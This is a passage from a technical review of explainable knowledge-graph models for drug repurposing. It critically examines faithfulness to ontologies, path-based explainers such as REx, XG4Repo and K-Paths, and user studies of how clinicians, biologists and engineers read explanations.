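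This is a good use of sound rules. A materials scientist or clinician can't evaluate a vector, but can immediately see that not everything is a publication. The rule is also certain to describe the model, whereas Galárraga relied on approximate rules to find an embedding model's bias towards male authors. But the restriction that makes the proof possible also helped cause the error. A standard network could use negative weights to avoid classifying people as publications, so it might follow fewer absurd rules.

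### Faithful to an ontology

A check against existing knowledge can also start with statements that experts already accept. An ontology is a collection of such statements, for example that every PhD student is a student and that nobody is both a student and a professor. In *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026) tested whether embedding models conform to them.

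If Alice is a PhD student, these two statements prove that she is a student and rule out that she is a professor. They leave open whether she is a teaching assistant. Mashkova and Hoehndorf call a model logically faithful if it scores provable statements above open ones and open ones above impossible ones. Weaker levels of their hierarchy require only that provable statements beat impossible ones, or that impossible ones come last. The strictest level also puts the open statements in order, by the share of possible situations in which they are true:

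$$P(\alpha \mid O) = \frac{\#(O \cup \{\alpha\})}{\#(O)}$$

The denominator is the number of situations that agree with the ontology $O$, and the numerator is the number of those in which the statement $\alpha$ is also true. In one of the paper's examples with two individuals, these numbers are 576 and 425, so the statement gets $425/576 \approx 0.74$.

Elsewhere in this report, an explanation is faithful if it reports what a prediction depended on. Here, "faithful" describes a model's ranking, not an explanation. An explanation can be faithful even when the ranking is not. For example, if a network labels Alice a publication, the rule "everything is a publication" explains the label faithfully, although the label contradicts any sensible ontology.

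Mashkova and Hoehndorf tested seven embedding models on a small ontology of pizzas and on part of the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do. The table gives results for pizza statements of the form "every C is a D". The last three models in the table were designed for ontologies. The column "Three not in order" shows how often a model failed to put a provable, an open and an impossible statement in the right order.

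| Model | Provable above impossible | Impossible not below open | Three not in order | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50% | 50% | 83% | |
| TransE | 61% | 61% | 79% | 0.20 |
| DistMult | 52% | 47% | 82% | 0.05 |
| ComplEx | 53% | 45% | 82% | 0.08 |
| BoxE | 42% | 73% | 90% | 0.10 |
| ELEmbeddings | 70% | 48% | 74% | 0.14 |
| EmEL++ | 73% | 49% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Box2EL | 74% | 60% | 76% | 0.17 |

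None of the models was faithful at every level. TransE had the best MRR, but in 61% of comparisons it scored an impossible statement at least as high as an open one. In drug repurposing, such a model would rank combinations that experts have already ruled out alongside new hypotheses a laboratory might want to test.

The pizza ontology has only 106 classes and 62 training statements of this form, so DistMult is unlikely to have learned much from it. Results were somewhat better on the larger set from the Gene Ontology, where Box2EL did best but still got the order wrong half the time. Results also depended on the type of statement. The models designed for ontologies did very well on statements that two classes have nothing in common. On statements with a combined condition ("everything that is both C and D is an E"), two of these models almost always ranked impossible statements above provable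 ones. Mashkova and Hoehndorf traced this to the published code, which leaves out a term of the training formula.

Part of the general problem comes from the random false examples used in training, which lower the scores of open and impossible statements alike. Mashkova and Hoehndorf instead drew the false examples only from statements that the ontology rules out. This produced fewer ordering errors than random replacement in all 12 combinations of model and statement type, by up to 13 percentage points, but in most combinations more than 43% of the comparisons were still in the wrong order.

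## Models that predict by finding a path: REx

REx predicts which disease a drug may treat by following links in a knowledge graph from the drug to a disease. The facts along this path also serve as the explanation. Nunes and colleagues based REx on MINERVA, a path-finding model from 2017 that is rewarded for reaching the right disease. They made this reward larger when the path goes through specific entities instead of generic ones, on the assumption that such paths explain more.

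### The walk and its reward

REx uses an agent to walk through the graph. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. It starts at the drug and, at each step, either follows a link from its current position or stops. A neural network calculates a probability for each option from the drug, the current position and the steps so far. The target disease is not an input, because in practice the agent has to find it.

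Suppose the agent is at drug X and the network gives "binds protein P" a probability of 0.6. From P, it gives "associated with disease Y" a probability of 0.5. The agent therefore takes this path with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Models of this kind sample many paths and rank the diseases by the paths that reach them.

During training, each path $p$ earns the reward

$$R(p) = R_{\text{fidelity}}(p) \times R_{\text{relevance}}(p)$$

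Fidelity is 1 if the path ends at the correct disease and 0 otherwise. Despite the name, it does not measure whether an explanation is faithful. Relevance is the average information content of the path's links, and a link's information content is the average of that of its two entities. For an entity $v$, it is

$$IC(v) = -\log \frac{\deg(v)}{|G|}$$

where $\deg(v)$ is the number of facts that mention $v$ and $|G|$ is the number of facts in the graph. Hetionet has about 2.25 million facts. With logarithms to base 10, an entity in 2,250 of them has an information content of 3, and one in only 225 has 4. The term is there to discourage paths like one that Nunes and colleagues describe for sunitinib and renal cancer: sunitinib is an antineoplastic agent, such agents treat cancer, and renal cancer is a cancer. Every step is correct, but an oncologist learns nothing from it.

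An entity can also have many links because many people have studied it, or few because the graph splits it into several near-duplicates. The best-performing version of REx therefore groups similar entities into clusters and counts each cluster's links separately for each relation.

### Better accuracy, for unclear reasons

Nunes and colleagues tested REx on Hetionet and two other medical graphs, PrimeKG with nearly 130,000 entities and OREGANO with more than 98,000. They compared it with MINERVA and with PoLo, which Liu, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2021) built by giving MINERVA an extra reward for following types of path known to be useful. The table shows the MRR for these methods and for two versions of REx that each lack one component.

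| Model | Hetionet | PrimeKG | OREGANO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 0.370 | 0.359 | 0.220 |
| PoLo | 0.402 | 0.344 | 0.259 |
| REx | 0.427 | 0.376 | 0.278 |
| REx without relevance | 0.392 | 0.376 | 0.244 |
| REx without early stopping | 0.407 | 0.370 | 0.264 |

REx did best on all three graphs, and on Hetionet it scored well above DistMult's 0.287. Its lead over PoLo there was 0.025, which is within the variation between training runs (standard deviations were as high as 0.028). REx ranked the right disease first in only 34% of the Hetionet tests, so most of its top predictions come with a path to a disease that the test did not count as correct.

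In their plain-language account, Nunes and Pesquita conclude that interpretability and performance can reinforce each other. The evidence for this is mixed. On PrimeKG, the relevance reward made no difference to the MRR. On Hetionet, the benefit depended on how they calculated information content. REx scored 0.392 without the relevance reward, 0.391 with the simple formula above, and 0.370 with the clustered version. Only clustering by relation raised the MRR. The MRR measures only whether the agent finds the right disease, so a higher value doesn't show that the paths explain more.

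Early stopping, the other component, keeps paths short by halting the agent as soon as it reaches the correct disease, which requires knowing the answer. Using this rule during testing would give REx an unfair advantage, because the agent would stop at the right disease but might continue past wrong ones. The paper's main text doesn't make clear whether the rule was used in testing. Without early stopping, REx still scores higher than both competing methods on every graph, though only by 0.005 on Hetionet and OREGANO.

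### Bupropion and nicotine dependence

Bupropion came onto the market as an antidepressant in 1985. Doctors noticed that patients who took it smoked less, and in 1997 it was approved as an aid to quitting. Hetionet does not record this second use. Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing*, who created Hetionet, checked whether the graph could have predicted it. Their model, which is simpler than REx and weighs up different types of path, ranked bupropion ninth for nicotine dependence. It found 365 paths between the two, including these:

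- Bupropion binds the protein of the gene CHRNA3, and CHRNA3 is associated with nicotine dependence.
- Bupropion causes terminal insomnia (waking too early), varenicline also causes terminal insomnia, and varenicline treats nicotine dependence.

CHRNA3 codes for part of a receptor that responds to nicotine, so the gene path shows a pharmacologist how the drug might work. The pharmacologist can then test the idea, for example by measuring whether bupropion blocks the receptor at ordinary doses. The path doesn't show whether bupropion blocks or activates the receptor, because "binds" covers both.

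The insomnia path contains no mechanism, since waking up early does not help anyone stop smoking. It is at best a clue to one. Himmelstein and colleagues suggest the shared side effect could point to a shared mechanism, and varenicline does bind the same receptor protein, but a reader who saw only the insomnia path would have to find that out separately.

REx's reward could easily favour the insomnia path. Suppose that both drugs and the gene have an information content of 4, nicotine dependence has 3, and terminal insomnia, as an uncommon side effect, has 5. The links of the gene path then score 4 and 3.5, an average of 3.75, while those of the insomnia path score 4.5, 4.5 and 3.5, an average of 4.17. Clustering would change these numbers, but information content would still measure how specific an entity is, and a side effect can be very specific without having anything to do with how the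 drug works.

### The same drug in different graphs

Nunes and colleagues found that the explanations depended heavily on the graph. On Hetionet, REx clearly favoured paths through side effects, while on OREGANO it mostly used genes. On PrimeKG, it produced many paths made up only of "indicated for" links.

Hetionet's contents probably account for much of this pattern. The graph has 138,944 facts about side effects but only 11,571 about which proteins drugs bind. Drugs with recorded side effects have 130 on average, while drugs with recorded binding have about eight binding proteins. An agent starting from a typical drug therefore has far more routes through side effects than through the proteins the drug binds.

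The PrimeKG paths are even less informative. Such a path might run from a drug to a disease it treats, then to another drug for that disease, and then to something else the second drug treats. A clinician learns from it only that the two drugs share one use and might share another. For example, propranolol and lisinopril both lower blood pressure, and propranolol also reduces tremor. The same kind of path would lead from lisinopril to tremor, although lisinopril works differently and is not a treatment for tremor.

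REx's showcase example has similar weaknesses. One path in its explanation of why vincristine treats hematologic cancer relies on the fact that vincristine and a related drug, vinblastine, can both damage hearing. Another goes from vincristine to lymphatic system cancer, which the drug already treats, and then through the gene TIA1 to hematologic cancer. Nunes and colleagues found support for these links in the literature, but none of the links they discuss involves tubulin, the protein that vincristine binds to stop cells from dividing.

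A mechanism may therefore be missing because the graph has a gap or because the model tends to follow other paths, so its absence is weak evidence against the drug. Running the same query on a second graph is an easy check.

### Choosing among twelve paths

On Hetionet, REx found an average of 12 relevant paths per prediction. To combine them into one explanation, it groups them by type, which is the sequence of entity types and relations without the entity names. It keeps the path with the highest information content from each group and merges these into a small graph. It then adds classes from two reference vocabularies to show what neighbouring entities have in common. For example, vincristine and vinblastine are both vinca alkaloids.

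The merged graph covers different kinds of evidence, but it doesn't show which paths a reader should take seriously. Nunes and colleagues compared the types of path REx used with those that Himmelstein and colleagues had identified as useful. Of the 12 types REx used, eight fully matched the earlier list. (The paper gives the remainder as five, but eight and five make 13.) Most of the others resembled types on the list but contained "palliates" where the list has "treats".

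The paper calls the earlier list a ground truth of key mechanisms, which overstates what it contains. Himmelstein and colleagues selected the types statistically. They measured how much better each of 1,206 types separated known treatments from other drug–disease pairs than it did in scrambled graphs, where every entity kept its number of links but the links led elsewhere. These are some of the results, in percentage points of AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 50% and perfect separation 100%:

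| How the drug is connected to the disease | Improvement |
|---|---|
| It belongs to the same class as a drug that treats the disease | 23.3 |
| It resembles a drug that treats the disease | 22.8 |
| It binds the protein of a gene associated with the disease | 14.5 |
| It shares a side effect with a drug that treats the disease | 14.0 |
| It binds a protein in the same pathway as a gene associated with the disease | 7.6 |

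The best predictors in this list come from similar drugs, and the most detailed biological route ranks last. A shared side effect predicts almost as well as a shared gene. A match with the list shows that a type of path helps with prediction, but a pharmacologist looking for a mechanism needs a different criterion.

In *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility*, Bertl and Sinno (2026) propose a standard for explanations. An explanation should lead from the drug to its target, then to a pathway, a phenotype (an observable trait or symptom) and a clinical outcome, and it should give the source and uncertainty of each link. In their view, models such as MINERVA and PoLo meet only part of this standard. By this standard, an expert with twelve paths should start with any that name a target. The bupropion–CHRNA3 path would come first, even though it lacks a pathway.

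It also helps to check how many of the paths are independent. If nine out of twelve end with "varenicline treats nicotine dependence", they shouldn't count as nine separate arguments, because they all rely on that one fact and on the assumption that bupropion is similar enough to varenicline. The number of links each entity has also matters, since a drug with hundreds of side effects will share some with almost any other drug. *Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights* describes a tool for Hetionet that corrects for this by looking for types of path that occur more often than expected given how many links the entities have.

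Finally, the reader has to work out whether the drug would help or harm. Of the 100 drugs that Himmelstein and colleagues' model ranked highest for epilepsy, 77 suppress seizures, but 15 cause them. Because "binds" is ambiguous, drugs in both groups can have convincing paths through the right receptors.

Nunes and colleagues also asked two life sciences graduates to rate ten of REx's explanations alongside MINERVA's. REx received the higher ratings in all ten cases. Because the ratings measured satisfaction, they are evidence of plausibility. Two raters are also too few to show whether the relevance reward, the merging or the added classes led to REx's higher ratings.

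### What the path leaves unexplained

REx is more transparent than TxGNN in that its agent actually reached the disease along the path it reports, whereas the paths TxGNN displays may have played no part in its score. But the path doesn't explain why the agent chose it, because the probability of each step is computed from unlabelled vectors like those of an embedding model.

Those vectors could even contain the answer. The network takes the drug into account at every step, so it may have learned that paths from drugs like X usually end at disease Y, and then favour any route that leads there. In that case, X's vector would already have suggested Y, and protein P would only be a step on the path. Deleting the link between X and P and running the agent again, without retraining, would test this. If Y kept its rank because the agent now reached it through drug Z, P was not necessary for the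 prediction. Nunes and colleagues report no such test.

There is evidence that path-finding models can select steps on a poor basis. In *MARS*, DeLong and colleagues (2024) combined learned vectors with rules from pharmacology to find out how drugs work. They found that the number of links an entity had, rather than the rules, often drove the predictions. A path through a protein can therefore look like a mechanism even when the model selected the protein because it has many links.

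Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, checked whether people find such paths reasonable. They used a graph of general knowledge and had annotators judge about 103,000 paths as reasonable (1 point), partly reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). From these judgements they estimated scores for the paths that each model chose:

| Source of the paths | Average score of the paths found | Score with missing paths counted as 0 |
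|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 0.281 | 0.198 |
| AnyBURL | 0.384 | 0.380 |
| Best available path | 0.634 | 0.634 |

The last row shows that the graph often contained no reasonable path, but MINERVA still fell far short of what was possible, and AnyBURL's rules did better. For another path-finding model, more than 60% of the paths were unreasonable. For example, the model correctly predicted that the actor Chuck Connors died of natural causes, but its path went through the city of his birth or death. Many people in the graph were born and died in Los Angeles, and most people die of natural causes, so the path leads to the right answer but doesn't explain it.

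A path with a low score here can still be faithful. If the model did rely on the city, the path accurately shows a bad reason for the prediction, which warns any user who sees it. Accidental connections are more dangerous in medicine, where one through a gene is much harder to recognise than one through Los Angeles.

### Rules with visible weights

XG4Repo avoids the hidden choice of steps by predicting with rules. *Explainable drug repurposing via path based knowledge graph completion* (Jiménez, Merino and colleagues, 2024) describes how it starts from AnyBURL's rules. A generator then proposes sets of rules, and a predictor applies them to known treatments and learns how much weight to give each rule. The generator learns what to propose next from the rules that lead to correct answers. For each predicted disease, the user sees the rules that support it, with scores for their contributions,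 and can look up the matching paths.

For the chemotherapy drug epirubicin, XG4Repo ranked breast cancer first and lung cancer second. Jiménez and colleagues list the seven most important rules for each. The three at the top for breast cancer were:

| Rule | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The drug shares a side effect with a drug that treats the disease | 1,793 | 1,208 |
| The drug raises the activity of a gene that is active in an organ or tissue affected by the disease | 1,007 | 713 |
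| The drug raises the activity of a gene that regulates a gene associated with the disease | 636 | 302 |

The shared side effects contribute 39% of the listed total for both cancers. This makes some sense, because chemotherapy drugs that attack dividing cells tend to have similar side effects, so the rule in effect classifies epirubicin as one of them. The explanation accurately reflects how the model reached a reasonable guess, but it gives little reason why epirubicin would suit breast cancer better than lung cancer.

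XG4Repo reached an MRR of 0.612 on Hetionet, but this can't be compared directly with REx's 0.427. AnyBURL scored 0.520 in XG4Repo's test and 0.322 in the comparison by Nunes and colleagues, so the two tests must differ in difficulty. XG4Repo was tested on only 82 facts, and its lead over the other rule-based methods was within the margin of error.

Several of the models that Jiménez and colleagues compared suggested prednisone for osteoporosis, a well-known side effect of the drug. XG4Repo's own top ten did not include prednisone. Path-based models can easily make this mistake, because a drug that damages bone and a drug that protects it can both be connected to genes involved in bone disease.

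### Paths for a language model

*K-Paths* (Abdullahi, Murtaza and colleagues, 2025) separates finding the paths from making the prediction. It searches for the shortest paths of up to three links between a drug and a disease, keeps only one of each type, and retrieves ten in total. It then either turns the paths into English sentences for a language model or combines them into a small graph for a GNN.

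They tested this on 252 drug–disease pairs. The task was to decide whether each drug acts on the disease itself, only relieves its symptoms, or does neither. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds.

| Model | Without retrieved paths | With retrieved paths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 64.4 |
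| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.0 | 67.5 |
| EmerGNN (a GNN) | 68.4 (whole graph) | 68.1 |

The paths clearly helped the language models. The GNN did about as well with 11,905 facts as with 1.69 million, and it trained about seven times faster on the smaller set. But when Abdullahi and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama model for the task, short definitions of the drugs and diseases worked better than paths (79.9 against 76.7).

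In one of their examples, the language model at first rejected vincristine for muscle cancer and changed its answer after receiving two paths. One runs through kidney cancer, which vincristine treats and which resembles muscle cancer. The other runs through the gene TP53, whose activity vincristine lowers and which is associated with muscle cancer. TP53 is involved in many cancers, so that connection is not very specific. The example doesn't show which path changed the answer. Asking the model again with each path removed in turn would take only a few seconds, and the expert would learn more from the results than from seeing both paths side by side.

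The limit of three links also rules out some explanations, such as a four-link path from a drug to a protein, to a pathway, to another gene in that pathway and on to the disease. None of Hetionet's 84,372 facts about genes and pathways appear in the paths that K-Paths retrieved, so a pharmacologist who wants to see the pathway won't find it there.

A language model can also help choose the steps. *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (Jakhar, Dumontier and Celebi, 2026) criticises REx for judging how well a path explains something by structural stand-ins such as the number of links. In the paper's system, TESSERA, a language model ranks the possible next links and compares unfinished paths, while a search procedure records which early steps led to good paths. On a large biological graph, 13% of TESSERA's paths consisted only of links between proteins. Without the language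 model's ranking of next links, the share rose to 39%.

Jakhar and colleagues compared TESSERA's results with mechanisms compiled by experts for 15 drug–disease pairs. It found 83% of the entities in those mechanisms but only 33% of the complete paths. Some of its paths that didn't match may be valid alternatives, and some of the experts' mechanisms may have been in the language models' training data. TESSERA starts with a drug and a disease that someone has already paired, so its paths could help a pharmacologist plan an experiment, but they can't show why another model proposed the pair.

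## What experts ask of an explanation: DrugExplorer and later studies

A path can be faithful to the model and still be useless to the person who reads it. Few researchers have studied what makes a path useful to its reader. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) counted only two papers on helping people understand the explanations of graph neural networks, and one dealt with recommendations. The other, *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), describes how they designed DrugExplorer, the tool behind TxGNN's path display, and tested it with 12 medical professionals.

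### Paths, networks and lists

DrugExplorer is for biologists, physicians and pharmacologists who can test only a few drugs from a long list of predictions. Wang and colleagues started with how these experts explain drugs to each other. For example, ibuprofen relieves pain because it inhibits COX, an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins, which play a large part in pain. This explanation is a chain, so the team expected a path of stored facts (ibuprofen, COX, arachidonic acid pathway, pain) to suit experts best.

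They compared paths with two other displays. One listed the most important neighbours of the drug and of the disease, so readers had to connect them themselves. The other drew the important part of the graph as a network, which included the connections but didn't highlight them. All three displays used the same GraphMask scores. In a fourth condition, participants saw only the model's confidence.

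TxGNN's user study comes from this experiment, with the same 12 experts and 16 predictions, but covers only two of the four display conditions. Each expert judged four predictions per condition.

| Display | Correct judgements | Confidence (1 to 5) | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 79.2% | 3.54 | 58 s |
| Network | 66.7% | 3.17 | 92–93 s |
| Lists of neighbours | 54.2% | 2.69 | 92–93 s |
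| Confidence score only | 54.2% | 2.38 | 18 s |

Each row covers 48 judgements, so people answered correctly 38 times with the paths and 26 times with the score alone, a difference of one correct answer out of four per person. They were significantly more accurate, more confident and faster with paths than with lists. They were also significantly faster with paths than with the network, but the differences in accuracy and confidence were not significant.

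The extra conditions help with two doubts about the TxGNN result. One was that experts did better with paths only because they spent three times as long on each drug. With the lists, they spent five times as long as with the score alone and were no more accurate. So extra time alone doesn't seem to improve accuracy, although searching two lists for a common entry is different from thinking about a drug.

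The results also count against the other doubt, that experts might accept any prediction that comes with an explanation. Three quarters of the predictions were right, so this would have raised accuracy with the lists too, and accuracy with the lists didn't rise. Paths could still be more persuasive than lists without being more informative, because they look like mechanisms. Checking this would require separate results for right and wrong predictions, which this paper doesn't report either.

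Wang and colleagues also conclude from the experiment that experts may give inaccurate feedback on an explanation if they haven't used it for a real task. During the tutorial, one clinical researcher called the network "so much better than others". After judging the 16 predictions, the same person said that the paths contained everything necessary in a more direct form, and that the network was just nicer to look at. Two other participants changed their minds about the displays too.

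### Sorting paths by type

One prediction can come with dozens of paths. Like REx, DrugExplorer groups them by type. In a table called MetaMatrix, each column is a drug, each row is a type of path, and each cell contains the number of paths. Opening a row shows the individual paths.

For example, the row "disease, protein, drug" for depression shows that clozapine and clomipramine both connect to the disease through the gene HTR2C, and that clozapine also connects to it through HTR7. Wang and colleagues suggest that this additional path might be why clozapine ranks higher. But the model ranks drugs by multiplying vectors, not by counting paths, so a drug with one path can outrank a drug with ten.

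Grouping is most useful for comparing whole families of drugs. Among the predictions for Alzheimer's disease, Wang and colleagues found a cluster of diabetes drugs and a cluster of Parkinson's drugs. Diabetes drugs such as repaglinide had short paths, some through a single protein, while the Parkinson's drugs had only longer ones, such as a path through a part of the cell where two proteins occur together. An expert who finds the longer type of path unconvincing can set aside the Parkinson's cluster without opening every path in it.

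But a type can mix good paths with bad ones. One path for repaglinide goes through the protein CYP2C8 to ibuprofen, then through the protein BCL2 to Alzheimer's disease. Wang and colleagues describe the two drugs as having the same target protein, but CYP2C8 is a liver enzyme that breaks down many drugs, so the path shows little more than that the body breaks down repaglinide and ibuprofen in a similar way. TxGNN's tretinoin example had the same problem with albumin. MetaMatrix puts such a path in the same row as one through a protein that both drugs actually act on.

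The Parkinson's cluster raises a different problem, because some studies advise against giving these drugs to people with Alzheimer's disease. Wang and colleagues argue that the model had still found a real association that was missing from its training data. That may be true, but a clinician asked the model for a treatment, and these drugs may harm the patient. Counting harmful drugs as successes also makes it hard to say which predictions would count as failures.

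Users can also hide any type of path they find unconvincing, which makes the display easier to read but doesn't change the prediction. If an expert hides all paths through shared tissues, and the prediction depended mostly on those, the remaining paths look like a convincing biological case for a score that depended little on them. DrugExplorer could avoid this by switching off the hidden links in the network and showing the new score next to the old one. Wang and colleagues plan to use what experts hide as training feedback, which would at least bring the model closer to the edited display.

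### How the experts read the paths

Ten of the 12 participants then explored diseases they chose themselves and discussed the experience in interviews of about 25 minutes. All participants had relied first on their own knowledge to judge predictions. Nine looked at the explanation even when they already knew enough to decide, partly to check how good it was. When participants knew neither the drug nor the disease, they asked whether the path made biological sense. Five considered a protein that connects the drug directly to the disease to be strong evidence. One said that two proteins in the same tissue were "more like a correlation".

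Encouragingly, Wang and colleagues saw no blind trust among the experts. But experts most need an explanation when the drug and disease are unfamiliar, and in those cases the experts in the study could judge only by how plausible the path seemed.

A pain physician who often prescribes drugs for unapproved uses explained how a path would fit into real work. The physician would look for candidates with a sensible explanation, verify the mechanism, check that the drug has no adverse effects, try it on patients who hadn't responded to standard treatments, and run a clinical trial if it seemed to work. DrugExplorer helps choose the candidates, but most of the later steps depend on information about doses and safety that a path through proteins doesn't contain.

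Five participants asked for more detail about the entities and links. One wanted to know exactly how a protein was involved in a pathway before accepting it as evidence. DrugExplorer can't get such details from its model, which represents only the type of each link. Adding them from a database would make the display more useful, but it would then include facts that had no influence on the prediction. Showing the two kinds of information in different colours would be a simple way to distinguish them.

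Three participants pointed to a more dangerous misunderstanding. DrugExplorer draws thicker lines for links that matter more to the model's prediction, but a reader can easily take a thick line to mean a strong biological effect. A drug may bind a protein only weakly and still have a thick line because the model relies on that link for many predictions.

### Publications before paths

Experts at a drug company spent most of their time on other evidence when given a choice. *molIEreVIS* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a display for molIEre, which Boehringer Ingelheim uses to find new diseases for a known drug mechanism. The system collects evidence from genetics, gene activity, proteins and publications, converts each kind to a number between −1 (against) and 1 (in favour), and adds the numbers using weights that experts have chosen. It doesn't predict links in a knowledge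 graph.

Suppose the literature scores 0.9 with a weight of 0.5, genetics scores −0.2 with a weight of 0.3, and the other sources score zero. The total is 0.45 − 0.06 = 0.39. The user can see that the literature produced the high score, and can switch it off and watch the disease fall in the ranking. The user has a good reason to do this because, as Alnouri and colleagues mention, few people have written about new kinds of drugs, so a score based on publications puts those drugs at a disadvantage.

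A flow chart shows how the raw evidence turns into the final score. For psoriasis and a drug mechanism that blocks the receptor IL1RL2, it shows gene activity contributing almost nothing. Earlier steps in the chart show much more supporting evidence than opposing evidence, but the two nearly cancel because molIEre compresses large amounts of evidence to fit the common scale. If 100 units in favour become 0.9 and 20 units against become 0.8, only 0.1 is left. An expert can find this distortion because every step is visible, unlike in an embedding model.

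Three company experts tried the display in sessions of about 70 minutes, thinking aloud. One understood molIEre's calculations well and another hardly at all. When they could explore freely, all three spent most of their time on the underlying evidence. They especially liked the publication abstracts, where the display highlights the passages molIEre counted as support. One expert found that one disease had more publications and another had newer ones, and wanted to compare them side by side.

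The knowledge graph comes last, as an independent check. Users can look up paths between the drug's targets and the disease in PrimeKG, again grouped by type. Two of the three experts found this part overloaded. Alnouri and colleagues explain that there can be thousands of shortest paths and that the experts don't normally work with paths. Still, one expert said of a single path, "I would definitely have missed this". Another used the length of the paths to judge how well researchers had studied a connection, which is sensible but has nothing to do with mechanisms.

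In DrugExplorer's experiment, paths did better than lists and networks, but publications were not an option. The molIEreVIS sessions suggest that experts prefer to read the evidence behind a link when they can. This is only weak evidence, because the sessions involved three people and did not measure how well they decided. Still, it seems right to use the flow chart to explain the score and the paths to show what else is known. Since molIEre did not use the paths, experts don't have to wonder whether they affected the score.

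### Engineers who look for mistakes

Knowledge engineers build and repair the graphs that these models learn from. For *Towards Explainable Automated Knowledge Engineering with Human-in-the-loop*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl interviewed 13 engineers and researchers between August and November 2023. Seven were from universities, two from research institutes and four from companies. Ten said they would need an explanation to understand how an output came about, and five said they would need one to help them find and fix errors.

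Each participant also chose a familiar task and discussed published examples of explanations for it. Only five of the 28 reactions were positive, and nearly half were negative. The most common complaint was that an explanation contained too little information to account for the result. Some participants also doubted that a method could find a good path for every prediction.

Both participants who discussed link prediction rejected the training facts that Kelpie had returned. One accepted a path from another model, and the other found it reasonable but not fully trustworthy. Two opinions about one slide are too few to show which method is better, but they contrast with Kelpie's own study, in which people could usually tell what removing or adding the facts would do. An engineer can know what would happen without a fact and still not know whether the fact is a good reason, or what to repair.

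Four of the 13 asked for a sign of how confident the model is, including the option of a "don't know" response. A single score is a poor indicator of confidence, since Méroué and colleagues found that retraining often changes which entity ranks first. Training the model with five random seeds and showing how many of the five versions agree would come closer to what the engineers want.

Almost none of them used the published methods. When they had to explain a model to someone else, they most often picked examples, including errors and borderline cases. Researchers have done little to persuade them to use the published methods instead. Of the 84 papers on explainable graph construction that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 58 either didn't evaluate their explanations or only commented on a few examples, and 12 involved human evaluators. The review's search ended in 2022, so it doesn't cover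 the newer tests.

*Explainable and Interactive Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (Wehner, 2026) presents RootFinder, a system that helps experts trace physical faults in the production of electric vehicles. Its knowledge graph describes the production process and the sensors in it. A causal Bayesian network, which models how some variables influence others, predicts missing links of the form "this measurement affects that one". The structure of the process rules out many candidate links in advance. For example, a leak at the final test can't have caused a bad weld three stations earlier.

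RootFinder shows the experts its predicted causes with explanations, and they can respond with simple feedback, such as marking a link as wrong. Based on interviews with experts, Wehner compares this with other kinds of feedback, including correct examples, rules, ratings, and choices between two explanations. A rejection is quick to give but ambiguous. If someone rejects "the weld temperature caused the leak", the temperature may be irrelevant, or it may matter only through another variable that the explanation left out. A rule such as "temperature affects leaks only through the seam width" would remove the ambiguity but takes far more effort to write.

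Asking people to choose between two explanations is a compromise, and Wehner uses such choices to train a path-finding model called LiEr. Like REx, LiEr learns from a reward, but its reward depends on which explanations people prefer. The test on a vehicle production line used artificially generated fault causes, so it is better evidence that the model can learn from these choices than that factory staff can make them reliably. Factory staff can often inspect the machine and find out within hours whether an explanation was right, which gives them an advantage over clinicians.

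### One prediction, three readers

Suppose a model predicts that drug X treats disease Y and shows the path through protein P. A clinician needs to know whether X acts on P at a tolerable dose, whether the effect helps or harms, and how good the evidence is. Bertl and Sinno's standard, which follows the path to a clinical outcome, comes closest to covering these questions.

A biologist can base an experiment on a single link, such as the binding between X and P, if it is new and easy to measure, even if nobody knows yet how P affects patients. A complete, well-documented path may interest the biologist less, because others have probably tested it already.

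An engineer who maintains the model needs almost the opposite. If the prediction depended on albumin, or on Y occurring in thousands of facts, the engineer needs to see that. A display that removes implausible paths makes the clinician's work easier but hides this evidence, which the clinician would also be better off knowing about.

These differences follow from what people have to do next, and the studies only loosely support them. The DrugExplorer paper doesn't report separate results for physicians and researchers, and the knowledge engineers never saw a drug prediction. Job titles may also be a poor guide to what people want from an explanation. When researchers grouped experts by their comments on explanations, the largest group included both laboratory biologists and AI specialists.

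### Explanations for Elena and Leo

That grouping comes from *Agentic Personas for Adaptive Scientific Explanations with Knowledge Graphs* (Nunes, Guerreiro and Pesquita, 2026), which adapts REx to different readers. The new version favours paths that a simulated expert would like, as well as paths through specific entities.

To create the simulated experts, Nunes and colleagues asked 11 real experts to rate and comment on explanations from several models. REx's drug repurposing explanations scored 4.0 out of 5 for validity, against 3.1 for MINERVA's. A version of REx without the added classes from reference vocabularies scored 3.7 for validity and the same 3.9 for completeness as the full version, so the classes seem to add little.

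The experts' comments came to 15 written responses. A clustering program sorted them into a group of 13 and a group of two, and a language model turned each group into a character:

- Elena wants a solid mechanism. She distrusts shared side effects and vague relations such as "causes", but accepts detail that supports the mechanism.
- Leo wants a short explanation with one clear connection and little else.

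During training, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays one of these characters and rates REx's paths for validity, completeness and relevance. If a path reaches the right disease and its entities are specific enough, its reward is the average of the three ratings, scaled to between 0 and 1. Less specific paths get a fixed reward of 0.25 or 0.10.

The adapted model predicted about as well as before, with an MRR of 0.438 on Hetionet against 0.427 for REx. Its explanations are still built in. The persona changes which paths the model learns to follow, which is more honest than leaving the model unchanged and rewriting its explanation to please the reader. As a result, Elena's and Leo's followers use different models, which may rank diseases differently.

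Twenty-two people with a biomedical background compared the results with those of ordinary REx. Three questions about their preferences assigned 12 of them to Leo and 10 to Elena. Each then saw ten drug–disease pairs with two explanations, one from REx and one adapted. Participants in Leo's group preferred the adapted explanation in 63.3% of cases, and those in Elena's group in 76.0%. The average ratings, out of 5, were:

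| | REx | Leo | Elena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.44 | 4.02 | 3.77 |
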